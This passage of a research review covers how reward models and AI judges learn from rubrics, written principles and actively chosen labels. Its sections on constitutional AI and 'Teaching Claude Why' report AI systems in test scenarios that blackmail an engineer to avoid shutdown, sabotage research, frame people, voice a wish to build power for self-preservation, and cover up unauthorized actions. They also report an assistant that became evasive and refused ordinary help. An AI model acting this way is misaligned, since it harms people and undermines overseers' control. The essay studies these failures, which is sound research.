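Labels mattered for choosing among criteria. Judges averaged 65.0% when Roy and colleagues kept the criteria that most often distinguished responses, and 68.6% when they instead kept those that usually favored the response people preferred. A criterion such as brevity may distinguish many pairs of responses but favor the preferred one only half the time.

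Other results suggest that judges don't already know everything they need, or at least can't state it on request. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tested a learned bank of criteria with five judges. They averaged 80.6 with the bank, 57.4 with no rubric and 57.3 with criteria they had written themselves.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which adapts the method to images, argues that judge models have the knowledge they need but lack a structured way to apply it. Its results only partly support this. A model-generated rubric raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 67.2% to 70.2%, and adding examples of human preferences with reasons raised it to 85.0%. Most of the second increase came from pairs shown in reverse order, where accuracy rose from 54% to 80%. The examples may have mainly made the judge less sensitive to order, as the paper's argument would predict, but it still needed them to improve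 this much.

### Common criteria and specialist knowledge

The benchmarks may make preferences look easier to reduce to a few general criteria than they are. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that general criteria were enough on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, three of the four benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used, and that adding domain-specific criteria did not help. These benchmarks mostly test qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as correctness, safety and following instructions. On a more varied set of Chinese users' preferences, adapting the criteria to the domain raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%.

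Xie and colleagues derived their rubric from general conversations, and it helped most on conversations. On RM-Bench it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 6.6 points for chat, 2.6 for maths and 2.1 for code. Accuracy on safety prompts that deserve an answer was effectively unchanged, falling by 0.1 points. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that general criteria may miss what matters in specialized fields.

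One of their examples shows how such criteria can transfer. The task was to write a C++ function that returned a pair of values, and one response returned a list of numbers instead. The judge missed this without the rubric but caught it when told to check whether the response met the requirements. The criterion contains nothing about C++, so the judge must already have been able to recognize a wrong return type and needed only a reminder to check. A reminder to check the facts would help much less with a drug interaction that the judge had never learned about.

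### Writing new criteria for each prompt

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) trains a model to write new criteria for each prompt instead of using a fixed rubric. To create training examples, a language model sees a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses and writes two kinds of criteria. "Hard rules" are requirements in the prompt, and "principles" are qualities that distinguish the better response. The same model uses these criteria to judge the responses. The researchers discard any pair the model judges incorrectly, and they discard the whole rubric if the model judges fewer than half of the prompt's pairs correctly.

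OpenRubrics trains two models. The first learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, because with a new prompt no one yet knows which response is better. The second learns to use the rubric to choose between responses. In one example, the prompt asked for a description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs, and the rubric included the length limit as a hard rule and originality as a principle. The OpenRubrics judge rejected the response that broke the limit, while two other judges chose it.

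The two trained models, both based on Qwen3-8B, averaged 70.1% across a range of benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics. In a medical test based on HealthBench, training on science and medical examples raised the score from 51.8% to 68.3%. This gain is much larger than Auto-Rubric's, but both the rubric writer and the judge were trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better criteria.

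For the medical and science prompts, the researchers had other reward models, including the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs, rank the responses. The criteria therefore explain those models' preferences, and the medical result doesn't show that doctors' judgments can be turned into good medical criteria. A mistake that the reward models share with the rubric writer would pass the consistency check.

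The generated rubrics may also be incomplete. *Rubricon* (2026) found that OpenRubrics produced an average of 7.9 criteria for its HealthBench questions, while physicians wrote 14.7. On another professional benchmark, the averages were 11.8 and 30.5. A short rubric can still be good, but rubrics for the same request do seem to differ in substance. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a finding that judges were about 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones, and that generating more model-written rubrics brought diminishing returns. The judges could apply the right criteria when they had them, so the difficulty was in identifying which criteria a particular request needed.

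Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) argue in *From Cases to Criteria* that the requirement behind a criterion transfers to other situations, but its wording often doesn't. Suppose someone wants a hotel for two nights for no more than $300, including fees. A rubric for another hotel request might limit the price per night and ignore fees. A rubric for a restaurant booking that checks whether the total includes the service charge might be more useful, because both requests require the total to include every charge.

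Their system starts from existing human-written rubrics. It links each criterion to a general requirement, such as staying within a budget, and records the request it came from. For a new request, it drafts a rubric using the relevant requirements and similar past cases, then revises each criterion using others that share its requirement, including some from unrelated topics. On RubricBench, which has human-written rubrics for general requests, judging accuracy was 53.3% with this method, up from 47.1% with rubrics written from the request alone. That closed 22% of the gap to human-written rubrics, so most of what people had put into those rubrics still didn't transfer.

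## Training on principles that people write

Developers can also ask a doctor to write a principle and have a model make the choices, instead of having a model infer criteria from the doctor's choices. A doctor who writes "the advice matches the urgency of the worst plausible cause" could influence thousands of comparisons she never sees.

### From a sentence to thousands of comparisons

The best-known way to train a model on written principles is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to give feedback that would otherwise come from people. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) divides the training into a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, a model revises its own answers to fit the principles and then learns from the revisions.

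In the reinforcement learning stage described in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), people or a model write many questions, and another model answers each one twice. A feedback model then receives the question, both answers and a principle, and estimates the probability that each answer is the better one. These estimates train a reward model, whose scores train the assistant.

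The estimates take the place of a person's choice in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the feedback model gives answer A a probability of $q$, the training penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which is lowest when the gap between the scores is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If the feedback model is 80% sure that the ambulance answer is better, training moves the gap towards 1.4. For one of their models, Kundu and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because this had made behavior more robust in earlier work. No single comparison could then call for a gap of more than 0.4.

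People choose the principles, decide what kind of questions to ask, and write a few worked examples for the feedback model. The choice of principles can be partly automated. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical analysis of 300 conversations to reduce 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15, four of which were about cultural sensitivity.

The feedback model, instead of a human annotator, decides what a principle implies in each case. For the patient with panic attacks, it has to decide whether a heart attack is still a "plausible" cause after three normal results in a month. If it decides a heart attack isn't plausible, it will probably do the same for most similar patients. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the reward model will learn a consistent misreading as if it were the doctor's own view.

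One attraction of a constitution, according to *Public Constitutional AI*, is that people can read and understand the principles a system follows. But the doctor can't tell from the sentence she wrote how the feedback model applied it, so she would still need to check a sample of the comparisons.

### Specific and general principles

Kundu and colleagues tested whether one broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones. Their models are now very old, but few other experiments have varied how broad a principle was while keeping the cases the same.

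The researchers wrote four specific principles for each of five traits that an assistant might express: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They worded the general principle in nine ways, such as by asking which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. For each comparison, they gave the feedback model one relevant wording at random.

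They then trained three reward models with 175 billion parameters:

| Reward model | Principles | Questions and responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trait model | 20 specific ones | About the five traits |
| Special humanity model | Nine wordings of the general one | The same as for the trait model |
| General humanity model | Nine wordings of the general one | 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits |

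The same feedback model made the comparisons for all three, so any difference between the trait model and the special humanity model must come from the principles.

On nine tests closely related to the five traits, the trait model did best, although the humanity models nearly matched it on some. The humanity models did worst on statements about an AI's right to its own identity, where they preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to what is good for humanity. A feedback model could reasonably rate an AI with a sense of identity as harmless to humanity, so a developer who wants to discourage such statements would be safer writing a principle against them.

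The order reversed on ordinary harmful content, such as toxic or illegal advice, which none of the training questions targeted. The test used 500 pairs of responses for which four crowdworkers agreed on the less harmful one. Both humanity models were more accurate than the trait model, and the general one also beat a reward model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness. The general principle therefore transferred better to unnamed harms, although the specific principles gave better control over the behavior they named. Widening the range of questions helped too, since the general humanity model was consistently better than the special one at recognizing ordinary harm.

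The principle was less general than "do what's best for humanity" makes it sound. Three of the nine wordings explicitly concern the AI's own interests, goals or desires, which is close to what the trait tests measured. The wider range of questions also started from the same five traits and 44 questions people wrote about them. Ordinary harmful content is further from this material, so the result on it is better evidence of transfer, but pairs on which four people agree probably include few hard cases.

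Applying the general principle also required a capable model. Reward models with 52 billion parameters or fewer did much worse on the trait tests, even though they learned from the same comparisons. Today's models are far more capable, so that size no longer matters much, but a weak judge may still need more specific instructions than a strong one.

### What else the general principle changed

Kundu and colleagues next used the general humanity model to train an assistant. They compared it with one trained on Anthropic's usual constitution, which dealt with harmful content directly. The reward models for both assistants also learned from the same 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness.

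Crowdworkers found the two assistants about equally helpful and almost equally harmless, but the humanity assistant was much less likely to express a desire for power or survival. When a user asked what the assistant would do if others wanted to take away something essential to its survival, a typical answer from the usual assistant included "Building up my own power to deter others." The humanity assistant replied that its role was to serve people rather than to ensure its own survival.

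Without the human comparisons about helpfulness, the general principle worked badly. The assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps, and in one answer it told the user to consult a human expert and offered to change the subject. Crowdworkers penalized this because they had been instructed to, but the same assistant scored as the least harmful of the three on an automatic measure. A medical assistant trained only on the doctor's principle about worst plausible causes might similarly learn to send everyone to hospital.

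The principle also made both humanity assistants neutral on nearly every statement about religion, politics and personal preferences, which nobody had asked for. When asked whether it would say that immigrants should be welcome, one replied that AI systems shouldn't express opinions on issues that people should decide. Many people would approve of that answer, but it doesn't obviously follow from wanting what is best for humanity.

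Kundu and colleagues call this dependence on the model's interpretation a potentially huge problem. The interpretation will reflect a particular culture and period, and presumably comes from the model's training text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which draws a comparison with legal interpretation, adds that any resulting bias may be hard to detect before people start using the system. More specific principles leave less room for interpretation, but somebody has to anticipate what they should cover.

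### Showing good behavior and explaining it

Anthropic's current constitution is much longer than nine sentences. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss a 20,000-word document that covers Claude's values and character and is used in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors, so people did not write it alone either.

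Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of turning this kind of document into training material. They wanted to fix a problem found in the Claude 4 models and other companies' models, which sometimes did seriously unethical things in fictional scenarios where an AI was working on its own. In one scenario, the AI learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can blackmail him.

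Almost all of Claude 4's training in harmless behavior used ordinary chats, where the model only had to reply to a user. Kutasov and colleagues think this training didn't cover situations where the model acts by using tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from stories and other text. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

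The obvious remedy, training on cases like the test, barely helped. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's usual reward model worked even worse, probably because that model scored behavior poorly in this setting.

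In another version, the researchers gave the AI extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, then removed them before training. The AI behaved well with or without the instructions, but it said more about its reasons when it had them. In one transcript written with the instructions, it explained that changing performance data would mean falsifying records, and planned to object through the proper channels. In a transcript written without them, another AI spent most of its answer analyzing its goals and briefly ruled out sabotage at the end.

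The most efficient training material came from a different kind of situation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, but the assistant doesn't have to act. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defenses affect without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

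The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average across three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training material | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, good behavior with better reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
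| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The 15% and 3% results come closest here to comparing examples with reasons. Both sets used the same kind of scenarios and showed the AI making the right choice, and the results changed little when the researchers used 8,000 transcripts from each set. However, the extra instructions may have changed other things besides the reasons, such as the AI's tone or its willingness to defer to people.

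Training on the advice achieved the same result as training on the larger set, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. But Claude generated the dilemmas after reading a summary of the problem the researchers were worried about, that a model might take extreme action to advance its own interests. The users in the dilemmas could typically reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, much as the AI could in the test. The model therefore applied a similar moral lesson in a different role and format, moving from advising a person to acting alone. That is still a considerable change, but a smaller one than the change from chest pain to medicines would be if the two had no lesson in common.

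Most of the improvement also depended on a revision step, in which Claude reread each piece of advice it had drafted alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it to fit that section better. Without this step, misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The principle made much difference only after a model had worked out in detail what it implied for each dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues report no human verdicts on the individual dilemmas, so Claude seems to have made most of the judgments that a human labeller would otherwise have made.

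### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution before any chat training. Claude wrote documents that looked like ordinary internet text, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, some of them critical of the constitution. To keep them varied, it listed about a hundred types of document, divided these into several thousand subtypes, and wrote and revised documents for each. Documents that discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution, taught it better than ones that presented it as instructions.

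Training on a collection of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. A well-constructed collection with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because they measure only blackmail and the models were trained differently.

The stories showed AIs behaving well and described their reasons and feelings. Few resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut the remaining misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues included examples of good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

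When the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, the model remembered the constitution less accurately, though the two formats were closer on open-ended questions about values. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorize it. But their answers still differed depending on whether the question was about what Claude thinks or what "you" think, which suggests that the models had learned some of the material as facts about a character.

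The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the reinforcement learning tasks but kept the users' requests the same. Performance on the test scenarios improved somewhat faster, even though the tools weren't useful for the tasks. Varying the context of a request can apparently help transfer even when the request stays the same.

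Anthropic has tried a related method, Model Spec Midtraining, on open Llama and Qwen models. According to a reader's comment in an online discussion of *Teaching Claude Why*, the models learned simple invented values in one context, and those values then affected their answers to loosely related questions. This would suggest that the effect isn't limited to Claude, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

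### Good test results and narrow changes

Separate audits measure transfer better than the scenarios the researchers were trying to fix. Training on cases like the test nearly eliminated misbehavior on the test but didn't reduce it in an automated assessment covering a wider range of behavior. The model trained on advice had the best overall result of those compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such cases. These two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are the more reliable comparison.

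The results support using varied training material that explains good behavior rather than only demonstrating it, but they don't show how abstract human labels should be. Kutasov and colleagues compared kinds of training material that differed in format, amount, subject and quality, as well as in how much they explained. People provided much the same input throughout, mainly a long constitution and some instructions for generating data. No condition replaced the constitution with human verdicts on individual cases or with narrower rules. To test the effect of abstraction, researchers could keep the same dilemmas and rewriting step, but have Claude rewrite the advice using a broad value in one condition and specific rules in another.

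Anthropic's later experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

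Lindsey is explaining a team's priorities, not reporting an experiment, so the observation can't show which training methods failed. It is consistent with the May results, in which training on cases like the test changed behavior only narrowly. But Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Opus 4.5. If character training still often changes behavior only in narrow contexts, the low rates of misbehavior on three fictional scenarios probably made the training's effects look broader than they were. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover. A model could also score well partly by learning to recognize contrived dilemmas.

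### OpenAI's move from detailed guidance to values

OpenAI has moved towards broader guidance as well. In October 2026, it reorganized its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency (people's ability to make their own choices), and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address.

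This approach depends on general values transferring to unfamiliar cases, but those values differ from the kind of principle that Kundu and colleagues tested. Before the revision, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity was its own goal and not one that models should pursue autonomously. It wanted models to follow a chain of command consisting of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argued that it would otherwise be deciding moral questions for everyone through its training. The revised Spec keeps a chain of command and firm limits, so the values guide interpretation within rules.

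The values are also too broad to decide every case. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care in the Spec includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. That applies to the patient with panic attacks, but two doctors who fully agreed with it could still disagree about whether the patient should go to hospital a fourth time.

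The revision provides no evidence yet about whether values transfer better than detailed guidance. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and that the company is testing new ways to teach it. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on the old version and another copy on the new one, then compare how they behave in situations that neither version mentions.

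Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the change smaller than it looks. He argues that the values still work as rules of action and often conflict. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples have the same weakness as a hundred easy verdicts on chest pain. Telling a man with no history of panic attacks to call an ambulance fits harm minimization, care and human agency equally well, so it can't show which should come first. An example about the patient who has been to hospital three times, and says this attack feels like the others, would be harder to write but would show more about how to rank those values.

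## Choosing which topic or case to label next

A reward model can learn less from a hundred easy verdicts on chest pain than from two well-chosen verdicts on other cases, so a team should choose carefully which messages to show its doctors. Active learning means choosing which items to label next so that the model learns as much as possible from each label. The alternative is to pick items at random, which takes no extra work and is surprisingly hard to beat.

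### Labelling a tree of cases

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, describe a method that starts with broad groups of cases and divides them only where the labels differ. A program first arranges the unlabelled cases in a tree by similarity. The root contains every case, and each group splits into smaller ones until every group contains a single case.

An expert then labels a few random cases. The method uses these labels to estimate each branch's purity, which is the share of its cases that have the branch's most common label. If a mixed branch has purer sub-branches, the method splits it. Later labels go mainly to branches that are large or mixed. When the labelling budget runs out, the method gives every unlabelled case the most common label in its branch.

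Suppose a team has 1,000 messages, and a doctor labels some of them by whether the assistant should send the person to emergency care now. She labels 20 random messages, then 20 more that the method selects.

| Branch | Messages | After 20 labels | After 40 labels | Inherited label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 6 yes, 14 no | – | – |
| Chest symptoms | 400 | 6 yes, 2 no | 13 yes, 8 no | – |
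| Chest symptoms: tightness or pressure | 240 | 6 yes, 0 no | 12 yes, 0 no | Yes |
| Chest symptoms: pain when touched | 160 | 0 yes, 2 no | 1 yes, 8 no | No |
| Minor injuries | 600 | 0 yes, 12 no | 0 yes, 19 no | No |

After the first 20 labels, answering "no" for every message would be wrong about 30% of the time. Splitting chest symptoms from minor injuries lowers the estimated error to 10%. The method doesn't split the chest branch further yet, because only two labels cover pain when touched, which is too few to trust.

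The method divides the next 20 labels among the branches in proportion to each branch's share of the messages multiplied by its highest plausible error. At 95% limits, that error is about 60% for chest symptoms and 22% for minor injuries. The products are 0.24 and 0.13, so chest symptoms get about 13 of the 20 labels, compared with 8 under random selection. After 40 labels, the chest branch splits too, and all 1,000 messages have a label, with an estimated 18 mistakes.

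This works only if a label means the same thing throughout a branch. "The first response is better" can't be inherited, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. The team would have to record something like "the more cautious response is better".

The method's guarantee depends on how well the tree matches the labels. Suppose there is some way to cut the tree into $m$ branches so that inherited labels are wrong for a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases. For any tolerance $\eta$ that is at least $\varepsilon$, and with the setting that Dasgupta and Hsu used in their experiments, it is very likely that

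$$\text{error} \le 3\varepsilon + \eta \quad \text{after roughly} \quad \frac{m}{\eta} \times \text{(a logarithmic factor) labels}$$

If ten branches would get 2% of cases wrong and the tolerance is also 2%, the error will be at most 8% after some multiple of 500 labels. If the cases can't be divided into a few fairly pure branches, the guarantee is very weak. It also assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of each branch, and that each branch gets labels in proportion to its size. Dasgupta and Hsu show only that the version that favors mixed branches can't do much worse than random selection unless its error is already close to twice that of the best cut.

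Whether a good cut exists depends on how the program measures similarity. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, Dasgupta and Hsu's tree matched the labels well, and 400 labels were enough to find 50 branches whose inherited labels were about 88% accurate. When they grouped newsgroup posts by raw word counts, the branches matched the labels poorly, and better representations of the text helped. A tree of medical messages could similarly group them by tone when urgency is what matters.

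### A rare exception in a pure branch

All 19 labels in the minor injuries branch are "no". But suppose 12 of the branch's 600 messages come from people who have hit their head and take blood thinners, and the doctor would send them to hospital because they could be bleeding inside the skull. A random sample of 19 messages has a 68% chance of missing all 12. The team would need about 130 labels from this branch to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

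Without such a label, all 12 people would inherit "no". This would add only 1.2 percentage points to the overall error, well within the guarantee, because every mistake counts equally. A team could multiply each branch's share of the labels by the harm a mistake there would cause, but someone would have to anticipate that harm first.

Dasgupta and Hsu's method keeps taking some labels from branches that look pure, since they may not be. It can also find rare groups quickly. In a set of 43,500 records with seven classes, the rarest making up 0.014% of the records, the method found at least one example of every class with 880 labels, while random selection needed over 8,000. This speed depends on where the rare cases are in the tree. Twelve messages scattered among hundreds about cuts and bruises would be much harder to find than twelve in a small branch of their own.

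### Labelling features instead of cases

A doctor who labels only individual messages might read a hundred before one mentions blood thinners. If the team asked her whether blood thinners change the advice after a blow to the head, she could answer in seconds.

In *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009) tested this kind of question on two simple tasks. The tasks were to divide apartment ads into fields such as rent and contact details, and to divide references from research papers into fields such as author and book title. Users saw a feature, usually a single word such as "call", and said which field it indicated, instead of marking up whole ads. They could skip words with no clear answer.

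Each answer affects every unlabelled ad that contains the word. If $g_y$ is the target share for field $y$, and $\bar{p}_y$ is the average probability the model gives that field wherever the word occurs, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_y g_y \log \bar{p}_y$$

The target for "call" is 1 for contact details and 0 for everything else. One user decided that "included" could indicate either utilities or the apartment's features, so the target was one half for each.

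Users took about 4 seconds to label a feature, 2 seconds to skip one, and 0.7 seconds to label each word of an ad. In ten minutes, a person could therefore label up to 150 features or about seven whole ads. The researchers used these times to simulate ten minutes of work:

| What the simulated user labelled | Accuracy on ads | Accuracy on references |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 53.6% | 81.1% |
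| Texts the model was most uncertain about | 57.9% | 83.2% |
| Random features | 64.8% | 83.7% |
| Features chosen by uncertainty | 74.6% | 88.1% |

On the ads, labelling even randomly chosen features worked better than labelling carefully chosen texts. Labelling 22 whole ads gave an accuracy of only 66.1% and would take about half an hour at the same speed. The models learned from features and texts by different methods, so the choice between labelling features and labelling texts may not explain the whole difference. Three real users also got better results by labelling features.

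The best method chose features that were fairly common and occurred in text the model was uncertain about. Another method chose features by how uncertain the model was about which field they indicated. That method favors words that don't indicate any field, and it did no better than choosing the most frequent words.

For speed, Druck and colleagues considered only the 500 most frequent unlabelled features at a time. If only 12 messages mentioned "blood thinners", the term might never be among them. Medical features also depend on each other more than words in an ad do, since blood thinners matter a lot after a blow to the head and hardly at all for a splinter. A useful question would have to include both the drug and the injury, which makes it more like asking for a criterion.

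### Uncertainty, disagreement and diversity

For preference data, the simplest form of active learning is uncertainty sampling, which chooses pairs where the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. But a prediction can be near 50% because the model was trained on too few similar labels, or because people disagree.

To separate these causes, researchers train several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. If model $k$ of $K$ gives response A a probability $p_k$ of winning, the measure is

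$$U = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H$ is the entropy of a prediction, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Suppose every model predicts 50% for a pair of answers to the patient with panic attacks. Both terms are 1, so $U$ is 0. For a pair about two medicines, half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average is still 50%, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47, so $U$ is 0.53. Uncertainty sampling would rate the two pairs equally, but $U$ favors the medicines pair because a label there would show which models are wrong. A team could also compute $U$ for several different AI judges that give probabilities, much as the LMCA researchers included critiques on which their judges disagreed.

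In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested the measure on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and found that it worked no better than random selection. Labelling happens in batches, and the highest-scoring pairs in a batch were often redundant, with only about 70% of the prompts distinct.

Their own method, BAL-PM, chooses the pair with the highest value of $U + \beta \hat{H}$. The term $\hat{H}$ estimates how widely the chosen prompts would be spread across the language model's representations with this pair's prompt added, and $\beta$ is the weight on diversity. The estimate changes after every choice, so selecting one chest-pain message makes the method less likely to select another.

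BAL-PM needed 33% fewer human labels than random selection on Reddit summaries. On summaries of news articles it needed 68% fewer, even though all its training labels were about Reddit posts. Selecting for diversity may therefore help more with unfamiliar material, though selecting by disagreement alone also beat random selection on the news articles. The training pool had about 93,000 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so a team with few duplicate prompts might see a smaller reduction in labels.

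Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, combine uncertainty and diversity in one formula from the statistics of experimental design. If $d_i$ is the difference between the hidden representations of the two responses in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first wins, their method looks for the set of pairs with the largest value of

$$\det\left(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}\right)$$

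The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when the model gives both options in a pair an equal chance of winning, and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure of the winner. The determinant is large only if the pairs differ in many ways. In the model with three features (referral, hospitals and length), any number of copies of the original chest-pain pair gives a determinant of zero. The chest-pain, sore-rib and headache pairs together give 0.19 before training.

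Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods using three language models and two datasets. This one gave the best and most stable results, and retraining after small batches of labels improved them further. A reward model supplied the labels in place of people.

### Recent results against random selection

In 2026, researchers reported much larger savings in some cases and none in others. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer about 60,000 prompts. They compared ways of choosing two answers per prompt for an AI judge to label, then trained a reward model and an assistant on each resulting dataset. The table shows improvements over the starting model, in percentage points.

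| Pair chosen for each prompt | Reward model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be good | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| A likely good answer and a likely bad one | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |

The researchers treat differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 for assistants as insignificant. Compared with random selection, choosing the most uncertain comparison therefore didn't clearly improve the reward model, and it made the assistant worse. Looking for large gaps in quality worked best. The two methods that did this produced better assistants with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models needed 40,000 labels to match the full dataset without active selection, which is only about a third fewer.

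*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, arguing that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. Both recommendations could be right under Shen and colleagues' formula. A near-tie has a large $p_i(1-p_i)$, but two equally good answers may also be very similar, which makes $d_i$ small. Melikidze and colleagues spread their obvious pairs over tens of thousands of different prompts, so their success with large gaps doesn't mean that a hundred obvious chest-pain verdicts would be useful.

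The largest claimed reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The method generated 16 responses to each prompt and chose the pair on which 100 small reward models disagreed most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the method chose "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting assistant matched one trained the ordinary way on 200,000.

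But the new method also updated the assistant and the reward model after every batch, while the ordinary method collected all its labels first. Continuous updating with random pairs also did much better than ordinary training, so only part of the tenfold reduction in labels came from choosing pairs. The reported thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation, and another model simulated all the human choices.

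*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage from active selection. The researchers trained assistants with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters directly on preferences between the assistants' own responses. Their selection method chose the most uncertain prompts, then the response pairs with the largest predicted gap. It made each training cycle about 20 times slower but didn't reliably improve the assistants' win rate.

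Active selection did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with randomly chosen pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of about 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the change was less than half a point. The extra computing time also matters less when each label takes a doctor several minutes.

Large gaps may have failed here because the responses all came from one model and were more alike than answers from 30 models. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs of an assistant's own responses are already informative enough. Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues chose only which responses to compare, so their results don't show how to choose the next topic.

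### Noisy cases

People who compare responses typically agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time, according to Melo and colleagues. If doctors are evenly divided about sending the patient with panic attacks to hospital, the right prediction for that case is 50%. Uncertainty sampling would then keep choosing similar cases, even though more labels couldn't make the prediction more certain.

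Hierarchical sampling has the same weakness. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two branches of equal size. In one, 5% of the cases have the minority label, and in the other, 50% do. Their method takes ten times as many labels from the evenly divided branch. If only the other branch can be split into purer ones, random selection does better.

One remedy is to use disagreement between reward models instead of plain uncertainty. This now takes little extra compute because researchers can train many small networks on top of one large model. Asghari and colleagues added well under 5% to the number of parameters. The estimates can still be wrong, and having two doctors label the same sample from a branch is a more direct check. If they disagree about half the cases, the team should stop collecting single verdicts there and find out whether the messages lack a crucial fact or the doctors apply different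 standards. This check requires a second label for every case in the sample.

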